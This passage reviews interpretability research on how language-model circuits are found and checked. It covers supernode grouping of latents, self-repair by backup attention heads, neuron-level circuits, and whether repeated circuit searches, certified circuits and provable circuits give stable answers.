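*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports that an attribution graph for one short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B usually contains 600 to 5,000 latents and may take an experienced analyst about two hours to read. To make a graph readable, analysts combine related latents into supernodes. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", these might include "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin".

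According to *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), analysts group latents into supernodes by looking at the texts on which each latent fires most strongly and the next tokens it promotes or suppresses, then judging which latents play a similar role on the prompts under study. The latents in a supernode are therefore not necessarily duplicates. Latents for Dallas and Houston could share a supernode in a graph about Texas but would need separate ones if the question were which city is larger.

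Manual grouping also leaves out most of the graph. Birardi and Paulo's graph for the Dallas prompt has 1,182 latents, while a published human version groups only 21 into five supernodes. Those 21 carry just 30% of the influence from the input tokens to the output.

### Grouping latents by where they fire

*Semantic Optimal Transport*, by Cao, Do and Thai, automates the grouping with a distance between latents. For latent $i$, the method takes the set $T_i$ of token positions where its activation $a_i$ is highest and gives each position $t$ the weight

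$$w_{it} = \frac{a_i(t)}{\sum_{s \in T_i} a_i(s)} .$$

It represents each position by a vector $z_t$, which joins the model's activations at that position from every layer. Latents from different layers then have a common space for comparison. The distance between latents $i$ and $j$ is the lowest cost of turning one set of weighted positions into the other,

$$D(i,j) = \min_P \sum_{t,s} P_{ts}\,\lVert z_t - z_s\rVert ,$$

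where the rows of the plan $P$ add up to the weights of $i$ and its columns to those of $j$. Unlike the earlier plans between dictionaries, this one moves weight between tokens. A standard clustering algorithm then uses the distances to form the groups.

This distance suits split features because two latents can be close without ever firing on the same token. The two parts of the 70/30 split had a co-activation of 0, but the distance between them would be small if they fired in similar contexts. However, the distance doesn't measure how the latents affect the output. A latent that promotes "Austin" and one that suppresses it have a distance of zero if they fire in proportion on the same tokens.

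Cao, Do and Thai first used the distance to match latents between layers, and used a language model to judge whether descriptions of the matched latents meant the same thing. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the language model accepted 58.6% of these matches, compared with 20.4% of matches by decoder cosine. Between the first and last layers, the figures were 34.8% and 8.4%. In GPT-2 the advantage was much smaller, with 68.2% accepted against 66.2% for neighbouring layers. This test favours the transport method, because the descriptions come from the tokens on which each latent fires, the same information the distance uses. The two methods were nearly tied on the model's prediction loss when the researchers replaced the original latents with their matches.

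The circuit experiments reduced 50 latents to 5 supernodes and 200 to 20. These numbers were chosen in advance, so the tenfold reduction is a setting of the method, not a finding about the circuits. To score a supernode, a language model described it from three of its latents, then tried to pick out three other members mixed with three outsiders. Guessing would be right about half the time. The table shows the average accuracy over 200 circuits.

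| Grouping method | Gemma 2 2B, 50 latents | GPT-2, 50 latents | Gemma 2 2B, 200 latents | GPT-2, 200 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport distance | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Decoder cosine | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Distance between scaled decoder directions | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Language model reads all latents | 0.58 | 0.65 | too long to run | too long to run |

The transport method is best or tied for best in every column, but an accuracy of 0.60 is not far above chance, so many of the supernodes have no clear common theme. The score measures only whether a group has a recognisable theme, not whether the grouped circuit still reproduces the model's behaviour. The clustering also puts every latent into a group, although according to the paper's own theory, latents near a boundary should be left ungrouped.

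In another application, which comes closer to finding duplicates, the researchers grouped the latents of many circuits for similar prompts and counted how often two latents landed in the same supernode. Repeated grouping is better evidence that latents share a role than a single grouping on one prompt. In circuits for continuing numbered sequences, one set of latents that was repeatedly grouped together detects an opening bracket.

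### Grouping latents by cause and effect

Arora and colleagues' method takes account of the output. It gives each unit two profiles on each prompt. One lists how much of the unit's activation comes from each input token, and the other lists how much the unit adds to the logit of each likely next token. Let $a$ and $c$ be the cosine similarities between two units' input profiles and output profiles, with negative values set to zero. The similarity of the units on that prompt is the harmonic mean

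$$S = \frac{2ac}{a+c},$$

which is zero if either $a$ or $c$ is zero. If two units have an input similarity of 0.9 but push the output in opposite directions, $S$ is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.45.

They tested this on questions about state capitals, using the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B as units. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering algorithm. But the groups were not clearly separate. Units averaged 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how much closer they are to their own group than to the nearest other group. The boundaries between supernodes are therefore partly a choice.

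Birardi and Paulo instead test each latent on four or five additional prompts. One latent fires on "is" in the Dallas prompt, but on the additional prompts it fires on various short words, always just before "capital", so they label it "say capital". Their rules group 458 of the 1,182 latents into eight supernodes, which carry 53% of the input's influence on the output.

To test the groups, the researchers tried to make the model answer "Austin" when asked about each of the other 49 states, by suppressing that state's supernodes and amplifying those for Texas. This worked for 40 states with the automatic Texas supernodes and 38 with the human ones, compared with six when they changed the most influential latents regardless of meaning and none when they changed random latents. The automatic version has about 22 times as many latents as the human one, so most of its latents made little difference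 to this test. Across all pairs of states, 72.8% of swaps succeeded, compared with only 18.9% in a task where the model had to name a painting's artist.

The simplest approach is to give a language model written descriptions of the latents and ask it to group them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) starts with the 50 most influential latents and adds the others in batches. It instructs the model to separate latents that represent a word from those that promote it and those that suppress it, and to leave weakly related latents ungrouped. On two-step questions about capitals, the paper reports a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts, and it rates the groups as interpretable as human ones.

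All these methods group latents after a search has pruned the graph, so the three latents with effects of 0.08 would already be gone. To keep them, a researcher would have to group the latents first and then measure the effect of removing each whole group. That effect may not equal the sum of the members' separate effects, because the rest of the network can respond to a removal.

### When other components compensate

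In the name task described earlier, three attention heads of GPT-2 Small, called Name Mover Heads, are mainly responsible for copying the correct name to the output. When researchers removed them, later heads took over part of the copying. *Copy Suppression* (2023) calls this the first known example of self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer during factual recall can make another layer compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which would be an obvious explanation for backups because it switches off random units during training.

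Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures it by comparing the change in the right answer's logit with the change in the head's own direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5. The self-repair is $-0.5 - (-2.0) = 1.5$, and a search that removes one head at a time would measure only a quarter of the head's contribution. In Pythia-1B, many heads in the later layers had some self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most, but the repair was incomplete, so removing them still had a small effect.

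Components that aren't duplicates can also compensate for a removed component. *Copy Suppression* measured how much each later component's contribution to the logit difference changed after the Name Mover Heads were removed. Two heads that normally suppress the name favoured by earlier heads accounted for 39% of the total change. Without the Name Mover Heads, they have less to suppress. A head whose contribution rises from −1.5 to −0.5 counts as repairing the answer by 1.0, even though it never supports the right name.

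One way to detect backups is to remove several components at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 72 heads in the circuit for unchanging boxes form 2,556 pairs and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ subsets. A group of 12 components has only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all.

### The Lion King neurons

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers can study neurons directly instead of training dictionaries. Cammarata thinks researchers misread the classic examples of superposition, and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the proposal. They found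 that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as sparse autoencoder latents.

Even if individual neurons are readable, a model may spread a computation across many of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons a model needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, but about twenty times as many neurons per token.

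One demonstration in the essay uses a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar, the character who kills Simba's father. Removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B made it answer "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" at 0.91. The group matters to the answer, but the comparison doesn't show whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether other neurons could do the same.

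### A group that passes the usual checks

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied these questions in smaller models by testing every subset of 12 selected neurons. Yavuz measured the logit difference between the right answer and a chosen alternative, which the paper calls the margin, and intervened only at the prompt's last token.

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals, each with two options. Setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect of zeroing a subset of the 12 was almost exactly the sum of the effects of zeroing each neuron alone. Zeroing the whole group also reduced the margin on rephrased questions, and reduced it by 24% on ten new questions.

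These results do not show that the neurons carry the model's knowledge of capitals. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 compared with a typical size of 2.53. Setting them to zero had therefore removed an almost constant signal that the model needs to answer, and there was no evidence that this signal had anything to do with Paris or any other city. A comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this, because it only shows that the chosen group is unusual.

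### From Scar to Simba

The second study used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model must first identify Simba and then name Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", into the run on the full question. An answer counted as flipped if this made the model favour the intermediate answer, here Simba. The table counts questions. Two subsets are disjoint if they share no neurons.

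| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answer flipped | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generated text began with the intermediate answer | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Answer flipped with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flipped the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Disjoint subsets each flipped the answer | 3 | 7 | 7 |

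The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The groups also worked on rephrased questions but had little effect on other two-step questions, so they were more specific than the group in the first study. But copying activations from a different two-step question also reduced the margin by about 85–92%, so the groups were not entirely specific to the intermediate answer. Part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer.

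Disjoint subsets can flip an answer even if no neuron duplicates another. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 1.8, any four neurons flip the answer, and the group contains three disjoint sets of four. If the margin is 3.8, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. This may explain why disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Among the questions that the full group flipped, 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 had disjoint subsets that flipped the answer, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data and calls this result exploratory.

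Additive effects don't explain every case, though. If effects only added up and none were negative, two disjoint subsets could each flip an answer only if the whole group lowered the margin by more than twice its original size. In Gemma, the median reduction was 1.82 times the original margin, so at most five of the ten questions can have passed that limit, yet seven had disjoint subsets. In at least two cases, either the subsets lowered the margin less together than the sum of their separate reductions, as partial duplicates would, or other neurons in the group raised the margin. Across all subsets, the combined effect averaged about 80% of the sum of the members' effects, which fits the first explanation.

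The study is small and did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so it doesn't refute the original demonstration. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the margin and did not check what text the model generated with each. Yavuz did check four subsets on the Lion King question in Qwen. The model answered "Simba" with each, but all four contained the same two neurons.

The study may also have missed true backups because Yavuz chose neurons mainly for their individual effects, and a backup may have no effect until the neurons it replaces are removed. Testing the 4,096 subsets can still reveal alternatives among the chosen neurons.

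## Whether a circuit search gives the same answer twice

Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but a language model has too many connections to test every subset. A circuit search returns one candidate out of an enormous number, and a second search with other prompts or settings may return a different one. The two results might be rival explanations, partial descriptions of one mechanism, or noise. To tell which, researchers have to compare what the circuits do as well as which parts they contain.

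### Every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits made no errors.

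They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. Some neurons allow more than one interpretation. If a neuron adds two binary inputs, for example, it outputs 0, 1 or 2. A cut between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a cut between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. An interpretation of the whole circuit was valid if its gates were consistent with one another. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each.

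Starting from an algorithm also gave more than one answer. XOR can be described as "either but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity.

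The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, since circuits that differ by only one connection count as different explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. They call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that the accepted tests can't narrow the explanations to one, however much data there is.

### Circuits as estimates

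Circuit searches in language models are also subject to sampling error. A search usually scores each connection by its average effect over a set of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. In a later paper, Méloux and colleagues treat the resulting circuit as a statistical estimate and measure how much it varies.

In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of a connection typically varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With attribution patching, the faster approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the uncertainty to 5% of the mean. A search should therefore find the same strong connections when the prompts change, but connections near the cut-off can be included with one set of prompts and excluded with another.

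To compare two circuits, researchers commonly use the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}.$$

Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times and reran the circuit search each time, on three tasks and three models. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56. It was about 0.8 when they instead generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones.

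Changing the search settings could produce circuits with almost no overlap. On the name task in a Llama model with a billion parameters, one circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.07 with the most typical one. However, the circuits in that comparison had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so they are better evidence that the search failed than that the model has several mechanisms.

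Some of the variation is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a modified scoring method, CEAP, gives more stable circuits under resampling without making them noticeably less faithful. Existing methods also give stable results on some tasks. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlap between 0.8 and 1.0 when a search for circuits that handle animacy was repeated with three random seeds and different prompts.

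### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Low overlap between two circuits doesn't show that they work differently. Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task that stays the same while the words change. The model sees five random words, a target word and ten distractors, then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each word occurs in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples per condition in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

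In every model, the connections of circuits from the same band overlapped more than those of circuits from different bands, which made the circuits look specialised. But the gap was at most 0.032, and in the largest model even circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of only 0.39.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections found in all five conditions, added those unique to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the connections' own band and by 73.3 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. In the smallest model, 81% transferred. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by at most about three points in any model.

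Connections found in all five conditions were not enough to match the full circuits' accuracy. In the largest model, they recovered only 14% of it. If either of two connections can serve the same function, some searches will keep one and some the other, so the set found in all five conditions may contain neither. Including every connection found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuits' accuracy in the four models with more than 70 million parameters.

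An interchange intervention supported this without relying on the circuits. The researchers copied the activation at the final token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the common-word circuits' connections. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

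### A looser way of scoring

Researchers can score a circuit by keeping only its connections, or by keeping every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit. The second method lets information travel along routes that the search left out.

Makou and colleagues used both methods to score the connections common to all five conditions. Accuracy was 22 percentage points higher with the looser method in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest. A badly incomplete circuit can therefore look almost perfect. A high score from the looser method is evidence that the circuit includes the right components, but not that it includes the right connections between them.

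### Could the tests detect a real difference?

Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, switching off attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but left the memorised answers intact, while switching off the MLPs in those layers did the reverse.

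The researchers applied their usual procedure to these six. The average Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are as distinct as these, though two mechanisms in a pretrained model might overlap much more.

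### Thousands of defensible settings

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether two competent analysts who ran a circuit search on the same model would produce compatible accounts of it. The question has practical importance because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic.

Mahale used the name task on GPT-2 Small and varied seven choices: the search objective, the replacement activations, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed that selected the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale preregistered the analysis. One search objective crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold rule.

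A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where most of it lay and how large it was, such as "early layers, distributed". If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations give claim $c$, the chance that two combinations give different claims is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

This flip rate was 73.2%. If the nine possible claims had been equally common, it would have been about 89%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of combinations, and the next, "late layers, sparse", for 28.5%. Holding the evaluation metric fixed reduced the flip rate to 59.4%, a larger drop than holding any other choice fixed.

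Circuit size has a large effect on these figures. The circuits contained between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and size is part of the claim. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size, and compared both results with those for random sets of connections.

| Comparison | Circuits found by search | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Equal sizes | 27.5% | 42.3% |
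| Equal sizes, claim about layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

When circuits of all sizes are pooled, random circuits have a lower flip rate than those found by the search, because large random circuits touch every attention head and MLP and so all lead to the same claim. The search does better than random circuits of the same size, but it still places the behaviour in a different part of the model in more than a quarter of pairs.

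Differences in circuit size also explain much of the low median overlap of 4%. A circuit of 10 connections can't have a Jaccard index above 0.001 with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all 10. Mahale's counts imply that one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of all pairs, so the overlap in those pairs could not have exceeded 4%.

Mahale also compared the circuits' answers. Two circuits agreed about 60% of the time on whether they got an example right. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

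$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the search was not returning one mechanism in different forms, as Makou and colleagues had found for copying.

### Why the two studies disagree

Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the search method, corruption type and evaluation metric the same. In Mahale's study, the closest equivalent to changing the words is changing the random seed, and fixing the seed lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Most of Mahale's variation came from choices that Makou and colleagues held constant in their main experiment.

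Many of Mahale's circuits also may not perform the task, which would make them poor evidence about how many mechanisms the model has for it. A third of them had just ten connections, and accuracy at the low end of the size range was 51%. If an answer counts as correct when the circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one, guessing would score about the same. Every circuit that Makou and colleagues found in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. They used ACDC, whereas Mahale used gradient-based methods. When Makou and colleagues tried a gradient-based method on the copying task at the same circuit sizes, its circuits were at most 15% accurate in those models.

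The measures of function also differ. Makou and colleagues mainly asked whether a circuit stays accurate under new conditions, while kappa measures whether two circuits fail on the same examples. Two circuits can both stay accurate without failing on the same examples more often than chance. If each is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of examples, and kappa is zero.

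Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78–93% of examples. Their circuits averaged between 88% and 96% accuracy, depending on the model, so pairs with unrelated errors would agree on about 79–92%. The agreement figures alone therefore don't show that these circuits succeed on the same examples, and the evidence for one mechanism comes from the transfer and interchange tests. Conversely, a kappa near zero for Mahale's most accurate circuits, which are about 95% accurate, means only that their few mistakes differ.

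A coarse measure can also hide differences between searches. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes two searches for circuits of latents in Gemma 2 2B. The connections they found had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for one behaviour and 0.58 for sycophancy, but the steering vectors built from the circuits had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. These vectors average the latents' decoder directions, so they hardly depend on which connections the search found.

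The difference in tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Copying relies on a well-known mechanism, in which some heads record which token came before each token and others use that record to find the one to copy. The name task involves more groups of heads, including the backup heads described earlier, so a search has more alternatives to choose from. Neither study can separate the effect of the task from the effects of the other differences. Applying the transfer test only to the Mahale circuits that perform the task well would be more informative than comparing the two headline results.

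### Repeated searches and statistical tests

The simplest remedy is to repeat the search and keep the connections that appear in most runs. On the copying task, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. Their 75 searches took about 736 GPU hours, or roughly ten hours each.

Méloux and colleagues provisionally suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings of the prompts. The copying circuits would probably fail this standard, because repeated searches within a band averaged between 0.39 and 0.80. Yet when the researchers tested a circuit on the prompts from another sample of the same band, its accuracy changed by less than 2% on average in every model. The standard is therefore useful for deciding whether to trust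 a list of particular connections, but it can reject a circuit whose function is stable.

Mahale proposes reporting how many defensible settings support a claim. An analyst would list the settings in advance, run them all, and report the claim only if at least 80–95% of them support it, depending on the tolerance. Only 41.1% of settings support the most common claim about GPT-2 Small.

Makou and colleagues used a formal hypothesis test to check whether each circuit outperforms random sets of connections, rather than whether a second search would find the same circuit. They compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit beat all 100. A circuit no better than a random set would do this about once in 101 times. But random connections often don't form a path through the model, so they are easy to beat.

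The researchers used a stricter test for specialisation in subject–verb agreement. If word frequency makes no difference, the labels for the three matched bands are interchangeable within each sample. Three labels can be ordered in six ways, so three samples give $6^3 = 216$ possible labellings. They compared the observed advantage on a circuit's own band with the advantage under all 216. After correction for testing five models, only the 410-million-parameter model showed a significant advantage, of 1.9 percentage points.

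Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024) introduced hypothesis tests for the faithfulness of a given circuit. As Méloux and colleagues point out, these tests take the circuit as fixed. Another circuit could therefore pass them too. The tests are still demanding, and according to Makou and colleagues, many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the examples. The method deletes each example with probability $p$, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, with a statistical margin for the limited number of runs. If a component is neither included nor excluded consistently enough, the method abstains and leaves it out.

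Suppose someone then changes $r$ of the examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all of them, and the search sees the same data as before. The component's share of the runs can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$. It stays above one half as long as

$$r \leq \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}.$$

The researchers used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$ in their image experiments. These values give a limit of 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Covering five changes at the same $\tau$ would mean deleting about 89% of the examples in each run, which requires a large dataset. The researchers report guarantees for up to 59 changes in some settings.

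Anani and colleagues state that the decision about each certified component is guaranteed not to change, but the formula supports a weaker guarantee. Suppose a component appears in every run until someone adds an example that makes the search drop the component whenever the example is present. With $p = 0.6$, the component now appears in 60% of runs. That is still a majority but below 95%, so the method would abstain.

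On GPT-2 Small's name task, certified circuits matched the 100% accuracy of ordinary ones with 58% fewer connections. The gains on images look larger but are harder to interpret. On one difficult set of photographs, the full model was 7% accurate and the certified circuits were 94% accurate. However, the researchers tested each circuit only on images of the single class it was built for, so a circuit that always predicted that class would score 100%.

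The certificate also doesn't cover changes to the search method, the metric or the replacement activations, which caused most of the disagreement in Mahale's study. If a search makes the same mistake on every subset of the data, the certified circuit will contain that mistake.

### Provable circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit stays close to the full model. They use a verifier, a program that can establish limits on a network's output for every input in a continuous region. If $f_C$ is the circuit's output and $f_G$ the full model's, they prove that

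$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z)\rVert \leq \delta$$

for every input $z$ in the region, where $\delta$ is a chosen tolerance. They can also prove a similar limit for every value that the components outside the circuit could take on such inputs, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of replacement activation.

On four image tasks, only 9.5–46.5% of the circuits from an ordinary search stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the circuits from the provable method did, and they were only slightly larger. The ordinary search took less than a second on average, while the provable one took between 3 and 50 minutes. Current verifiers can't handle large language models, so the method has only been tried on small image networks.

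Even a proof of this kind doesn't guarantee that a circuit is unique. In one of Hadad and colleagues' examples, a network has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines the outputs of six components by XOR to return $x_2$. One component outputs $x_2$ and is a complete circuit. Two others output $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ means XOR. Together they also give $x_2$, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. The two circuits share no components, both match the network on every input, and each stops working if any of its components is removed. Preferring the circuit with the fewest components would select the first, but in another network two circuits could tie for the fewest.

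### Which checks the entity-tracking circuits have had

None of the repeated searches, specification audits or certificates described here covered entity tracking, and no one seems to have published a comparable audit of an entity-tracking circuit. However, researchers have run several related checks on these circuits.

The 72-head circuit for unchanging boxes has been checked the most. Prakash and colleagues compared it with random sets of heads, tested it in three fine-tuned models, which amounts to a transfer test, and ran new searches in two of those models. The 175-head circuits from the new searches contain almost all of the original circuit. Because they are so much larger, their Jaccard index with it would still be at most $72/175 \approx 0.41$, which could be mistaken for disagreement.

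Tang and colleagues swapped groups of heads between the "peach" and "watch" circuits and found direct evidence that different heads can do the same job in entity tracking. The test was lenient, however, because the right object only had to be among the two most likely next words. Oh and Demberg compared swaps with random sets of heads and searched for circuits in two model families.

These comparisons mostly concern sets of heads. For example, Prakash and colleagues' faithfulness test kept all the outgoing connections of the selected heads, as the looser scoring method does, so it is stronger evidence for the choice of heads than for the routes between them. The evidence for the routes comes from path patching and the position tests.

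Repeating the path-patching searches on new prompts and with other replacement activations would show which heads and routes are stable. The repeated searches would need to treat token positions separately, because in the box task the same head may matter at the box's first mention but not at the query. Makou and colleagues made one decision per connection for the whole prompt, so they could not distinguish two circuits that use the same connection at different tokens.
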